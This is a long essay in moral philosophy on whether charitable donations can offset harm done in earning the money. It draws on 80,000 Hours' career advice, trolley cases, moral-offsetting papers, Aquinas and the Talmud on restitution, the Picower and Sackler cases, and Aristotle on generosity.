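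A few years later, 80,000 Hours apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), admitting that it had sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple view" and had used it in partial defense of harmful jobs. The harm someone does can be smaller than it looks and still be large. The organization also noted that, according to most non-consequentialist theories, you may not shoot a man just because a hit man is about to.

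MacAskill then helped write 80,000 Hours' longer analysis of harmful jobs. In the vast majority of cases, it advises against taking a job that directly does serious harm, even when the good seems to outweigh the harm, and it gives five reasons.

First, the work might violate people's rights. Second, harmful work has harms that are easy to overlook. It can damage the reputation of the worker and of any cause she supports, wear down her character and motivation, leave her with skills from a shrinking industry, and make it more acceptable for others to do the same job without donating. Third, she is probably overestimating the benefits. If she compares many options and picks the one that looks best, she will tend to pick one she has overestimated, and she has even more reason to doubt her estimate if that option would make her rich.

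The fourth reason is moral uncertainty. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, about 24% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism and 26% toward deontology. Someone fairly sure that only consequences matter should therefore allow that she may be wrong, and should want to stay on good terms with people who disagree. The last reason is that there is usually a similar, harmless job that pays almost as well. For example, someone drawn to the worst parts of finance could try venture capital.

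Only the first of these reasons and half of the fourth depend on giving weight to something other than consequences. The rest are reasons to think the net effect is likely to be worse than it seems, so a strict consequentialist should take them seriously too.

80,000 Hours sorts the possible cases into four.

| Situation | The work | The donations | Take the job? | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
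| Net harm | Great harm, impermissible | A little good | No | Killing three people to save one |
| Net good, but arguably impermissible | Some harm that breaks a moral rule | Much good | No | Killing one person for organs that would save five |
| Net good and permissible | Some harm of a permissible kind | Much good | Maybe, if nothing better is available | Lying to save three lives |
| Harmless industry | Good | Good | Maybe, if nothing better is available | Saving three lives when you could have saved four |

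The second situation is hard to tell from the third. The article's rough impression is that many people would allow a rights violation once the benefits are about 100 times the harms. People closer to consequentialism might accept 10 times, and people closer to deontology might require more than 1,000. When the harm is only a side effect, or when those who lose have consented, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough. A poker player who wins a friend's money has done nothing wrong unless he cheated or the friend is an addict.

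The article then applies this to a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. It defines one unit of good as the value of giving a dollar to a random American, and estimates that a dollar spent on nets does 80 units of good. The donations therefore do about 4 million units of good a year, and at the prices of the time they were enough to save about seven lives.

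By one estimate, finance workers harm the rest of the American economy by about 30% of their pay, or roughly $70,000. By another, jobs that make a financial crisis more likely do $42,000 of damage a year. The article concludes that the benefits are more than 50 times the harms. If the two estimates are added together, which may count some harm twice, the ratio is still about 36 to 1.

That is short of 100 to 1, so the article also looks at what the worker does. Selling people mortgages while hiding the risk is impermissible, whatever the seller donates. Trading against wealthy investors who know the risks is more like the poker game. The article suggests that Warren Buffett's investing may do good in itself, because careful research makes share prices more accurate and buying after a crash steadies the market.

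Its list of jobs that probably do too much harm includes some that MacAskill had called merely controversial, such as weapons development. It also includes marketing payday loans. The authors say they haven't researched the list thoroughly, and that oil and gas might belong on it.

The advice has not softened since. 80,000 Hours first published the analysis in June 2017 and last updated it in March 2023, after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defined the practice as requiring the person to believe the job is morally neutral or positive. It tells readers who think they might be an exception that they are almost certainly wrong. In *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, a May 2026 interview on the economics podcast EconTalk, Todd again said he wouldn't recommend earning to give in a harmful career.

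These are rules for people choosing a job. They are less useful for judging someone who has already done the harm and made the gift, because most of the warnings are about risks that by then have either happened or not.

### Harm that no gift could cover

If the Wall Street veteran quoted earlier is right about mortgage securitization, the industry did more harm than its workers could have undone by giving away all their pay. Someone who judges by net effect can conclude that the industry did harm overall, even counting its workers' donations. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that many of the executives who oversaw reckless lending before the 2008 crisis did more harm than they could have undone by donating their income.

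This can't be true of finance on average, though. About 6 million Americans work in the sector, so if each did as much harm a year as seven deaths, the total would equal 42 million deaths a year. Only about 60 million people worldwide die each year from all causes.

A more troubling point, made in the Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, is that a banker can readily work out how many lives her donations save, while the harm done by her work is hard to estimate and she shares responsibility for it with thousands of colleagues. She will therefore tend to err in favor of the job. This is a reason to require that the good exceed the harm by a large margin, and a ratio of 50 to 1 leaves room for a fairly serious mistake.

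The same post argues that replaceability has no moral limit, because somebody else will always be willing to deal drugs, so a kindly drug dealer who gives to charity could use MacAskill's argument too. MacAskill replies in part that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that doing it would discredit the idea of giving. The post answers that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, and mentions that the Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centers.

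In a comment, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that the better line is between hit men, who violate people's rights directly, and law-abiding stockbrokers, who contribute to harm only indirectly. On this view, replaceability should count only when the harm is indirect. The post's author replied that if ten hit men each gave a victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, all ten would still be doing something reprehensible.

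Chappell's line seems sensible for most real jobs, but someone who judges only by net effect can't use it, because it gives rights independent weight. MacAskill can use it, since he holds that making a difference is one important moral consideration among others.

### Replaceability and collective change

In 2012 the Oxford Left Review published an exchange between Pete Mills, a socialist, and two members of 80,000 Hours, Todd and Sebastian Farquhar. According to the summary in *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, Mills complained that the replaceability argument assumes "there will always be bankers, that there will always be exploitation." Todd and Farquhar replied that the job will exist whether or not one person takes it, but that a campaign against banking might abolish it. They said that anyone who thinks campaigning would do more good should campaign.

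One reader of the summary put Mills's point more sharply, arguing that advice that is right for one person may be harmful if many people follow it. Suppose that ending some abuse would do a million units of good but requires 1,000 activists, each of whom could instead do 150 units of good by taking a lucrative job and donating. If only 300 people have joined, the next one to join achieves nothing, so she does more good by donating. If everyone reasons this way, all 1,000 end up donating and do 150,000 units of good, when together they could have done a million.

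The usual reply is that the advice holds at the margin, and that 80,000 Hours would change it if enough people followed it. This reply works when something gets less useful as more people do it, like visiting an unspoiled village on a travel agent's recommendation, but not in the example, where the advice to donate is correct at every step until there are nearly 1,000 activists.

Persuading 700 people to join at once would do the most good, so a consequentialist should favor it. The objection therefore counts against asking what difference each person makes individually, but it leaves open whether consequences decide. It also has little bearing on a man like the lender unless he could have joined a movement against such loans.

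### From careers to people

MacAskill ranks careers. He doesn't say that a donor in a controversial career is a better person than an aid worker, and his reasoning wouldn't support that claim. Sophie's fortyfold advantage comes from the pay in different jobs and the gap between good and average charities, neither of which depends on her character. He also grants that Schindler was an opportunist and a womanizer, while holding that what he did was admirable.

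A consequentialist could judge people by adding up the effects of their lives. This makes goodness depend heavily on luck, since a trader whose bonus tripled would become about three times as good by giving away the same share of it. Still, people who care about impact seem to talk this way naturally. When EconTalk host Russ Roberts asked Todd whether Jeff Bezos would have lived well if he had only made books cheaper, Todd answered that someone else would probably have built a similar business a bit later, and that Bezos could do far more by giving his money away effectively. That answer assesses what Bezos has contributed, but it does little to show whether he is a good man.

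Alternatively, a consequentialist can call people good if they have traits that tend to produce good results across the situations they are likely to face. The lender does badly by this test, because for thirty years he was willing to make loans that he knew would ruin people. If he had died a year before making his gift, he would have done nothing to offset that harm. But he was also willing to give away $90 million, which most rich people never do.

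Praise and blame have consequences too, so a consequentialist may also ask what good it would do to praise him. Todd complained in the interview that nobody comments when Mark Zuckerberg spends $50 million on a house or a yacht, but that Zuckerberg gets a lot of hate for funding medical research. If we want more gifts and fewer predatory loans, it makes sense to praise the gift and condemn the lending. But praise can also protect donors, as it may have protected Madoff.

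### A fraudster who gives everything away

MacAskill's donors all have lawful jobs. To see what follows if the net effect decides, we can consider a man who cheats 200 families out of $55,000 each and gives all $11 million to a charity that distributes mosquito nets.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500 on average, depending on the charity. Nets are the most expensive of the four programs on the list, at $5,500. At that price, the $11 million would save about 2,000 people, mostly young children, or ten for every family he robbed. The fraud therefore does more harm than good only if it is worse for the average family than ten deaths. Some victims of fraud lose their homes, and a few kill themselves, but the average harm can't be anywhere near that.

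The price wouldn't hold for a very large gift. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) states that $303 million, or 71% of the money it directed that year, went to programs other than its top charities, leaving about $124 million for the top charities. A gift of $11 million could be spent at roughly the usual price. Madoff's $20 billion would be about 160 times what the top charities received, and the cheapest ways of saving lives would be fully funded long before all of it was spent.

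A consequentialist has several ways to resist the conclusion that the fraud was right. The man might have been able to raise $11 million honestly, and if so, he should have done that. If the police catch him, a court may take the money back from the charity. A scandal could also put other donors off. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025, so a 2.6% drop for one year would cancel out the whole gift.

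These replies also give consequentialists a reason to condemn the man's character. Suppose ten people are willing to steal whenever their own calculations favor it. One gets away with it and saves 2,000 lives. The other nine get caught, and each does damage equal to 300 deaths through lost donations and ruined families. The net loss is equivalent to 700 lives, so the disposition is bad even though one theft turned out well. The advice from 80,000 Hours reflects this by ruling out all fraud for the sake of giving.

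But all of these replies depend on the facts, and we can stipulate that he had no honest way to raise the money, that nobody ever finds out, and that the nets reach the children. Someone who thinks only the net effect matters must say that he was right to rob the families and that it would have been wrong to leave them alone. MacAskill's defenses do not apply here, because no other thief was about to rob these families, and taking their money was the means by which he helped the children.

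Suppose the man repents before he has given anything away. He has $11 million in the bank, which he can use either to repay 200 families or to save 2,000 lives by donating to the malaria charity. On this view, he should donate the money unless repaying the families has some large indirect benefit.

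## The view that a gift to others does not repay the people harmed

Most people would probably tell the repentant thief to give the money back, for any of several reasons. They might think he should never have robbed the 200 families, whatever he meant to do with the money, and that no gift can change that. They might think the $11 million isn't his to give. Or they might think he owes a debt to those families, and that he can't settle it by giving money to children on another continent. These reasons don't always apply together. A lawful lender, for example, owns his profits but may still have wronged his borrowers and owe them something.

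### Killing one to save five

People who think that good results can't excuse every harm usually start with the Transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient to save five others. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) makes the healthy patient a young man who has come in for his yearly check-up and who refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs. Everyone she described the case to thought that the surgeon may not cut him up. But everyone also thought that the driver of a trolley with failed brakes may steer it away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. In both cases, acting would leave four more people alive than doing nothing, so something besides the number of deaths must explain the difference.

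Thomson considers an idea from Kant, that the surgeon would be using the young man merely as a means. To test for this, we can imagine that the person who would be killed vanishes just before anyone acts. The surgeon's plan then fails, because he needs the young man's organs. Turning the trolley still works, because nobody needs the man on the side track. The test also gives plausible results for ways of earning money. The thief couldn't get his $11 million without the 200 families, and the lender would have no business without borrowers. But an oil company could earn as much if the people its emissions harm didn't exist.

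Thomson thinks this test is too simple. She imagines a side track that loops back toward the five, so the trolley would hit them if the one man's body didn't stop it. The plan now depends on hitting him, yet she still thinks turning the trolley is permissible. The lender can also point out that his borrowers signed, whereas the young man refused, though how much this helps the lender depends on how free the borrowers were to say no.

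Thomson also considers a version in which the surgeon has a wrong to make up for. The five patients are dying because he poisoned them to inherit their money, and now he regrets it. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, and if he operates, he will have killed only one. Thomson thinks he still may not kill the young man for his organs. A wrongdoer may not save his earlier victims by harming someone new, even if that would reduce the total harm he has done. Madoff did something similar with money whenever he paid one client out of another's deposit.

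However, stealing $55,000 from a family is much less serious than killing somebody, and the thief would save ten children for each family he robbed. Some deontologists allow people to break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe, and presumably less is needed to justify a lesser wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who gets lost in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anybody thinks he should have frozen. So if the thief had no other way to save the children, even someone who rejects consequentialism might hesitate to say that he was wrong to steal. But a good enough reason for taking something doesn't cancel the debt, and most people also think that the backpacker should pay for the furniture afterward.

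### Doing harm and paying for it later

The thief robbed the families to give, but most donors with questionable earnings made their money for their own benefit. Some of them later give to make up for it, which is moral offsetting. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* gives the example of Jeff, who thinks that eating meat harms animals. Jeff works out that a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent as much harm as he does by eating meat for a year. He would rather donate than give up meat, so he eats meat and donates. If eating meat would be wrong without the donation, but doing both is permissible, Foerster calls this wrongness offsetting.

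This definition covers too much, so Foerster adds three conditions:

- **Harm.** The bad act must still do harm even when the good act goes with it. It would be wrong to drop your daughter off at soccer practice and never pick her up, but picking her up doesn't "offset" dropping her off, since no harm remains.
- **Avoidability.** It must be possible to do the good act without the bad one. If a man blocks the only path to five people who need rescue, and you step on his foot to get past, you aren't offsetting anything.
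- **Motivation.** The person must do the good act for the sake of offsetting the bad one. Foerster includes this mostly because motives affect how much praise or blame someone deserves.

The biggest problem for people who hope to offset harm is that they could avoid it and still do the good. Jeff could be a vegetarian and donate the $200 anyway. Suppose a man who is already rich runs a payday-loan firm as a sideline. If the loans do 50 units of harm and his gift does 80 units of good, the net good is 30 units, but he could have done 80 by making the gift without the loans.

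Moral theories differ on whether that better option counts against him. Foerster goes through the main ones without saying which is true.

| Theory | An act is permissible if... | Can a gift offset the wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing consequentialism, "possibilist" version | it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform | No. The best set includes the gift without the harm. |
| Maximizing consequentialism, "actualist" version | what would happen if the person did it is at least as good as what would happen otherwise | Yes, if the person would not have given without doing the harm. |
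| Satisficing consequentialism, applied to single acts | that act does enough good | No. Another act's results are irrelevant. |
| Satisficing consequentialism, applied to whole lives | the person's acts together do enough good | Yes. |
| Rule consequentialism, judged by compliance | it fits the rules that would do the most good if people followed them | Arguably not. Rules requiring the gift and forbidding the harm would do more good. |
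| Rule consequentialism, judged by acceptance | it fits the rules that would do the most good if people accepted them | Perhaps. People may keep to less demanding rules more often. |
| Kantian ethics | it treats each person as an end, never merely as a means | Arguably not, except perhaps for failures to help. |

For the man with the sideline, a possibilist compares 30 with 80 and concludes that the lending was wrong. An actualist asks what he would have done if he had not made the loans. If he would have given nothing without the guilt they caused, the actualist compares 30 with 0 and concludes that the lending was permissible. Some philosophers reject actualism because of results like this, in which a person's stinginess in effect excuses him.

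The Kantian exception applies only to the duty to help others. Kant thought this duty is imperfect, meaning that we must fulfill it only some of the time, so someone who has helped Gail may be free not to help Ben. He thought the duty not to lie is perfect, meaning that it always binds us. Past generosity could therefore excuse a donor for ignoring a charity appeal, but not for deceiving a borrower.

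A person whose only money comes from the harm is in a different position, because he couldn't have made the gift without doing the harm. John, Askell and Wilkinson discuss this situation in a footnote in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. They expect it to be uncommon and doubt that it is offsetting rather than choosing the lesser evil. It may be uncommon among air travelers, but it is common among people with questionable earnings. Our original lender, for example, probably couldn't have given $90 million if he had been a schoolteacher.

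If the lender could have made as much from a harmless business, the harm to his borrowers was unnecessary, as Jeff's meat eating is. If lending was the only way to pay for the children's treatment, it matters whether what he did to the borrowers is more like stepping on someone's foot or taking someone's organs. It also seems odd for him to describe thirty years of lending as a rescue, since he wasn't trying to rescue anybody at the time.

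### The arsonist who gives to fire safety

John and colleagues built a deliberately extreme case called Arsonist's Indulgence. Marvin loves setting fires, and he burns down a house with a family of six inside. To make up for it, he donates a large sum to an organization that improves the fire safety of new buildings in low-income countries, preventing at least as many similar deaths. Clearly, Marvin still acted wrongly. But his behavior resembles Nikita's, which many people find perfectly respectable. She flies from London to Thailand on holiday and pays for enough trees to absorb at least as much greenhouse gas as her flight emits.

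To find out what separates the two, John and colleagues sort offsets by whom they benefit. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. He might catch it before it lands, so nobody gets hurt. If it breaks her foot, he might pay her hospital bills and help around the house. He might instead donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, which helps children and mothers in poor countries.

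Of these, only catching the brick could mean that Hiroki did nothing wrong. Paying the bills helps Gemma, and not paying them may be a further wrong, but he has still injured her. *Can we offset immorality?* (Askell, 2016) gives an everyday example of this kind of amends, in which someone who has to miss a friend's game takes the friend out to dinner. The charitable donations do nothing for Gemma. The lender who pays for sick children abroad is doing what Hiroki would do by giving to UNICEF. Even Marvin's response is more closely related to the harm, since he prevents other fires.

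Perhaps a gift to strangers could offset a smaller wrong than arson. John and colleagues argue that it can't, because the following five claims each look plausible but can't all be true:

- For at least one wrong act, a gift that prevents similar harm to other people can make the act permissible.
- For some terrible acts, no gift can do this.
- If a gift can offset one wrong, then some gift, perhaps a larger one, can offset a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
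- If wrong A is at least as serious as B, and B is at least as serious as C, then A is at least as serious as C.
- Between any two wrongs that differ noticeably in seriousness, there is a possible wrong that falls in between.

Suppose some gift can offset breaking a colleague's pencil. We can line up a series of wrongs from the broken pencil to Marvin's fire, each very slightly worse than the one before. If a gift can offset one wrong in the series, some gift can offset the next, and so on up to the fire. But we agreed that no gift can offset the fire.

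John and colleagues respond by giving up the claim that gifts to strangers can ever offset a wrong. If they dropped the second claim instead, a murderer could make his crime permissible with a big enough donation. If they dropped the third, $10,000 for a workplace-safety group could offset breaking a colleague's arm, while millions couldn't offset breaking it very slightly worse. They also consider the idea that wrongs fall into separate groups by seriousness, so that killing is far worse than anything short of it. They answer that an act can have any probability of being a murder. If an act with a 2% chance is a little worse than one with a 1% chance, and so on up to certainty, then risky acts fill the gap between killing and lesser wrongs.

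The step about negligible differences is probably the weakest. It resembles the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Few people conclude that heaps don't exist. Someone who believes that gifts can offset small wrongs but not large ones could likewise say that the boundary is blurry. That reply would do little to help the lender, though, because causing people to lose their cars and jobs is not a small wrong.

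John and colleagues also suggest why offsetting seems to work. Someone who has already done harm may well be obliged to donate, and it is easy to confuse "she ought to donate" with "she did nothing wrong, because she donated." On their view, Nikita should pay for the trees but still shouldn't have flown.

### Offsetting for people who aren't consequentialists

A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that moral offsetting may be useful to deontologists and virtue theorists, because they also recognize that consequences matter. The idea looks most promising in the case of carbon offsetting.

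Foerster now thinks that carbon offsetting isn't moral offsetting. Many readers had taken his paper as a discussion of carbon offsets, so he published a correction on his blog, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (Vacchablogga, 2019). Jeff's donation helps other animals, not the ones he eats. But carbon emissions do harm only by contributing to climate change, and a traveler who removes as much carbon as she emits has not contributed to it. Foerster compares her to someone who repairs a car's bad brakes before driving it. The repair prevents the driver from running people over, rather than producing a benefit that outweighs running them over.

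This works only if emitting and offsetting leaves things as they would have been. John and colleagues deny that it does, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nikita's plane emits carbon in one place, and her trees absorb it later in another. Even such small changes grow until, decades later, storms and droughts strike at different times and places, which changes who lives and who dies. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies both that the net result is the same and that the net result is what matters morally.

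The best defense of offsetting that doesn't rely on consequentialism appeals to risk. When Nikita books her flight, nobody can know whom it will harm. She only changes each person's chance of suffering harm. The flight raises everyone's chance slightly, and the trees lower it by at least as much, so nobody can complain that she made their prospects worse. A deontologist can accept this defense because it doesn't trade one person's loss for another's gain.

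John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary named Carolina. She fires several rounds almost straight up, calculated to land on a crowd of civilians about 30 seconds later. Then she has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she has no idea who, so the vest lowers each person's chance of dying by as much as her bullets raised it. Even so, Carolina has obviously done something terrible.

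In *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, Byrne defends offsetting, including carbon offsetting, by arguing that you can make a person's death more likely without making it more likely that you will kill them. This distinction could separate Nikita from Carolina, because Carolina will have killed anyone her bullets hit, while it is less clear that an air passenger kills the victims of a storm fifty years later. But if indirect and unpredictable harms don't count as something the passenger does, emitting carbon wouldn't be wrong in the first place, a conclusion John and colleagues find absurd.

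In *Moral Indulgences*, Chan and Crummett (2019) call a person morally indulgent if they do something that would normally be wrong and then, to offset it, do something supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires) that is more good than the wrong was bad. They think it is permissible to pollute more than your fair share and then buy a large carbon offset, but not to murder one person and then save two others. They explain the difference by appealing to universalizability, which is roughly whether everyone could act on the same principle.

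Polluting too much passes their test if the polluter buys an offset larger than the excess. If everyone did this, there would be less carbon in the air than if everyone had kept to a fair share. Murdering one person and saving two fails, because if everyone were allowed to do it, nobody would be safe from being murdered. The lender also fails, because borrowers have no reason to accept a rule that lets lenders ruin them in exchange for treating children elsewhere. Borrowers might accept a rule that lets lenders charge high rates as long as the lenders pay into a fund that rescues borrowers in trouble.

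Scott Alexander responded to Askell's doubts about offsetting in the Slate Star Codex post *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017). He draws another distinction, between how good or bad the world is and the moral rules people must follow in how they treat each other. A traveler who spends about $70 to clean up more carbon than her flight to Europe released has made up for making the world slightly worse. A murderer has broken a moral rule, and saving someone else's life doesn't make up for that.

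All of these defenses work best when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Sophie's petrochemical job fits that description fairly well, especially since her donations might help the same people her emissions might harm. The defenses are weaker for a man whose borrowers lost their cars while the benefits went to other people's children.

### Giving away other people's money

A thief faces a simpler objection, which is that he is being generous with other people's property. Thomas Aquinas took this up in the thirteenth century. In *Whether one may give alms out of ill-gotten goods?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he sorts ill-gotten goods by who has a claim to them:

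- **Robbery, theft and usury** (lending at interest). The taker owes the goods to the person he took them from. He may not give them as alms, because he has to return them.
- **Simony** (selling sacred things, such as church offices). The seller may not keep the money, but the buyer was also doing wrong and deserves to lose it. It should go to the poor.
- **Prostitution.** Aquinas thinks the trade is sinful, but that the woman does no injustice in accepting payment. She may keep the money or give it away.

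For Aquinas, whether someone may give money away depends on whether somebody else has a right to it. Disgust at how the donor earned it is not enough to make the gift wrong. This distinguishes a thief, whose victims have a right to the money, from a donor whose line of work people merely dislike.

Taken literally, Aquinas's view of usury requires a lender to return all the interest he ever charged, which few people today would accept. His view of gambling is easier to apply. He thinks a man must return his winnings if he won them from someone who has no power to give their property away, such as a child, or if he lured someone into a game out of greed and cheated. A lender who hid the terms from a borrower is in much the same position as the cheat, even if no court ever orders him to pay.

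Aquinas also makes an exception that the repentant thief might cite. He holds that in extreme need all things are common property. A man may keep, or even take, what belongs to someone else to give to a person in desperate need, if there is no other way to help. He must first ask the owner if he can safely do so. A child dying of malaria is surely in extreme need, but the thief can ask the 200 families, and other people can pay for mosquito nets. The case is harder if the families refuse and nobody else pays. Anyone who accepts Aquinas's exception then has to take the 2,000 children's need seriously, even though the money isn't the thief's.

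Jewish law has a similar rule about religious acts. The Talmud's tractate Sukkah disqualifies a stolen palm branch for use on the festival of Sukkot, because using it would fulfill a commandment by means of a sin. The rabbis cite Isaiah 61:8, which they read to mean that God hates robbery in a burnt offering. Giving to charity is also a commandment, so the same reasoning suggests that a thief earns no religious credit by giving away what he stole. He has a duty to return it instead.

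In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant claims that the inequalities that make charity both possible and necessary come "for the most part" from government injustice, as Loriaux explains in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*. Kant then asks whether a rich man's help to the needy, on which the rich man prides himself, really deserves to be called beneficence in those circumstances. He doesn't answer directly. He is discussing people who may have become rich under unjust laws without breaking any, rather than swindlers.

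Calling a gift "beneficence" affects who owes what to whom. Loriaux describes Kant's duty of beneficence as one that nobody can enforce and that creates inequality of status between giver and receiver. A creditor, by contrast, can demand payment and doesn't have to be grateful for it. If Kant's suspicion is right, some of what the rich call generosity is late payment of a debt. This seems most relevant to the complaint that lawmakers wrote tax rules that favor people like Buffett. However, Kant's point is a poor way to distinguish between rich donors, because it applies to nearly everyone who is rich in an unjust country. It gives donors a reason to be modest, but it doesn't show that any particular donor did wrong.

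### Paying back the right people

In *Whether restitution must always be made to the person*, Aquinas argues that a thief can't settle his debt by putting the money to better use. Restitution makes things equal again, which requires returning what is missing to the person who has too little. If a thief gives the $55,000 he stole to a hospital, the family he robbed is still $55,000 short. Aquinas also says that someone who owes a great deal to his parents must help them with his own money rather than someone else's, except in extreme need.

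When Jeffry Picower, a philanthropist who invested with Madoff, died in October 2009, his estate had to decide whom to pay first. His will left most of his fortune to a new charitable foundation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Agreement to Recover $7.2 Billion for Victims* (2010), he had withdrawn $7,206,157,717 more than he put in, though others have reported $5.1 billion. His widow, Barbara Picower, agreed to give up the whole $7.2 billion for Madoff's victims, partly to settle possible government claims and partly so that the foundation could go ahead.

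The estate admitted no fault and maintained that Picower had known nothing about the fraud. Even if that is true, the money wasn't his, because Madoff's fund had no profits to pay him. The US attorney, Preet Bharara, called it "always other people's money" in CNN's *Feds nab $7.2 billion for Madoff victims* (2010). So a person can owe restitution without being guilty of anything, and making restitution doesn't show that the person is good, particularly when the government may sue.

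The returned Picower money covered more than a third of what Madoff's clients had lost. If the foundation had kept the money, it could have paid for a great deal of medical research, but the clients would in effect have been funding that research without being asked.

The philosopher Peter Singer (2019), in *Dirty money and tainted philanthropy*, argued that the Sacklers should apologize to the victims and to the families of those who died. He also argued that they should pledge their billions to reducing suffering instead of promoting the arts, if possible on the same scale as the suffering their wealth had caused. He said the money could go to effective nonprofits anywhere in the world.

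Under Singer's plan, the victims would get an apology while the money went to other people. That makes sense if the aim is to relieve as much suffering as possible. But someone who lost a son to OxyContin might not value an apology from people who then give their money to others.

Singer's plan is more appealing when the victims are dead, because nobody can return a life the way Barbara Picower returned money. The nearest thing to restitution is to stop doing the harm, admit to it, and help those still living with it, such as people addicted to opioids and children who have lost a parent. People who think that victims should come first should admit that helping them probably does less good per dollar than buying mosquito nets.

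Repaying victims often leaves more money for others than it seems, though, because debts to victims are usually limited. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's borrowers lost $10,000 each. He could repay them with $20 million and still give $70 million to the children. If the allegations against Clayton Homes are true, Berkshire Hathaway could probably compensate the mistreated borrowers for a small fraction of what Buffett has promised to foundations. Madoff couldn't have done the same, because he owed more than he had.

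Victims don't always have to get their money from the person who harmed them. Victor Tadros, whose argument John and colleagues summarize, thinks two wrongdoers can sometimes have a duty to swap, if each can compensate the other's victim more efficiently. Both victims still get what they are owed. The lender's gift to sick children isn't a swap, because nobody else is paying his borrowers.

### When the victims can't be found

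Sometimes the wrongdoer can't find the people he harmed, or never knew who they were. Aquinas says that if the victim has died, the money should go to the heirs. If the victim lives far away, the wrongdoer should send him the money, or put it somewhere safe and let him know. The wrongdoer may give alms on the victim's behalf only if the victim is completely unknown, and only after a careful inquiry.

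The Talmud's tractate Bava Kamma offers a similar solution for shepherds and tax collectors, who may have robbed too many people to remember. They must repay the people they recognize and spend the rest on public needs, such as storing water that some of the people they robbed might drink.

Giving to strangers can therefore be part of making amends, but only after a search for the money's owner has failed. The shopper who gave $40 to charity skipped that search, even though she thought she knew whose money it was.

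The choice of charity can also matter. John and colleagues argue that people responsible for a kind of harm are obligated to show that they are committed to preventing it. Doing so discourages complacency and can be a first step toward joining with others to end the harmful practice. So a lender who has lost track of his borrowers has a reason to fund debt relief or free legal help instead of a new concert hall, even though this would not repay anyone he harmed.

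### Why a charity can't clear the donor

Singer thinks that charities would be justified in accepting the Sacklers' money to reduce suffering. Even if he is right, that doesn't change what the Sacklers owe. A charity that accepts a gift has decided that it can use the money well, but it can't forgive the donor's debt to someone else. If I owe you $100 and give it to the Red Cross, I still owe you $100.

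Museums' treatment of the Sacklers illustrates the same point. Major institutions gladly took the family's money for years. *In Our Broken Economic System, All Nonprofits Face the Sackler Donation Question* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019) reports that by May 2019 the Metropolitan Museum of Art had joined those refusing it, and Britain's National Portrait Gallery had given up a planned $1.3 million. If accepting a gift cleared the donor, the Sacklers would have been innocent for decades and then become guilty when the museums changed their minds, though the family had done nothing different.

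A charity can even make things worse by accepting such a gift. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Giridharadas on Nonprofit Complicity in Evildoing* reports that New York State accused the Sacklers in a legal complaint of using philanthropy to "whitewash" their conduct. A donor can also use a gift to deceive himself. The website Catholic Bridge advises a woman to refuse her criminal brother's offer to pay for her education, because he could tell himself that his crimes were helping her and that he was "paying the taxes I owe God on my ill-gotten income." She would then find it harder to persuade him to stop.

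A charity may still have reason to accept such a gift. If a clinic turns down the lender's money, the children go untreated and the borrowers still get nothing. The clinic can take the gift without honoring him for it. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Legacy of Sackler*, one settlement forbade the Sacklers to seek naming rights at places like hospitals and museums until they had paid their opioid debts and left the opioid business worldwide. The rule didn't cover buildings that already had their name. Aquinas similarly held that a woman could give money from prostitution to the poor but not offer it at the altar, partly because of the scandal.

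## The view that motive and character decide

Suppose the lender repays every borrower he hurt and gives the remaining $70 million to the sick children. The children recover, and nobody has a claim on him any more. Then a reporter finds out that he did this on the advice of a publicist, who had warned him that a newspaper was about to investigate his company. Most people would think less of him, although the news changes nothing for the borrowers or the children. People who judge by motive and character think this reaction is right. In their view, a good person is someone who cares about the right things and habitually acts accordingly, and a gift counts in the giver's favor only to the extent that it comes from such a character.

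### Aristotle on generosity

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats generosity as the virtue of handling money well, between stinginess and wastefulness. A generous person gives to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time. He gives gladly, or at least without pain, and "for the sake of the noble," which roughly means because it is a fine thing to do. Aristotle would not call someone generous who gives for another reason.

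Generosity covers getting money as well as giving it. In *Book 4*, Aristotle writes that the generous person "will not take from wrong sources." His reason is that people who take from wrong sources prize wealth, whereas a generous person values it only as a means to giving.

That reason doesn't apply to every cheat. The man who robbed 200 families to buy mosquito nets also valued the money only as a means to giving. Aristotle describes wasteful givers rather like this man, who soon run short and, because they want to give and don't care how, take recklessly from anywhere. He denies that their giving is generous, partly because they give to flatterers, which the thief didn't do, and partly because they ignore where the money comes from. The second reason alone would be enough for Aristotle, because he thinks that proper giving and improper taking don't occur in the same person.

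This last claim is doubtful. The thief may care intensely about the children and think that ten lives matter more than one family's savings. Aristotle himself remarks that when people don't take what isn't theirs, we praise them for justice, not for generosity. So one could say that the thief is generous but unjust. He still wouldn't be a good person, since a good person needs both virtues.

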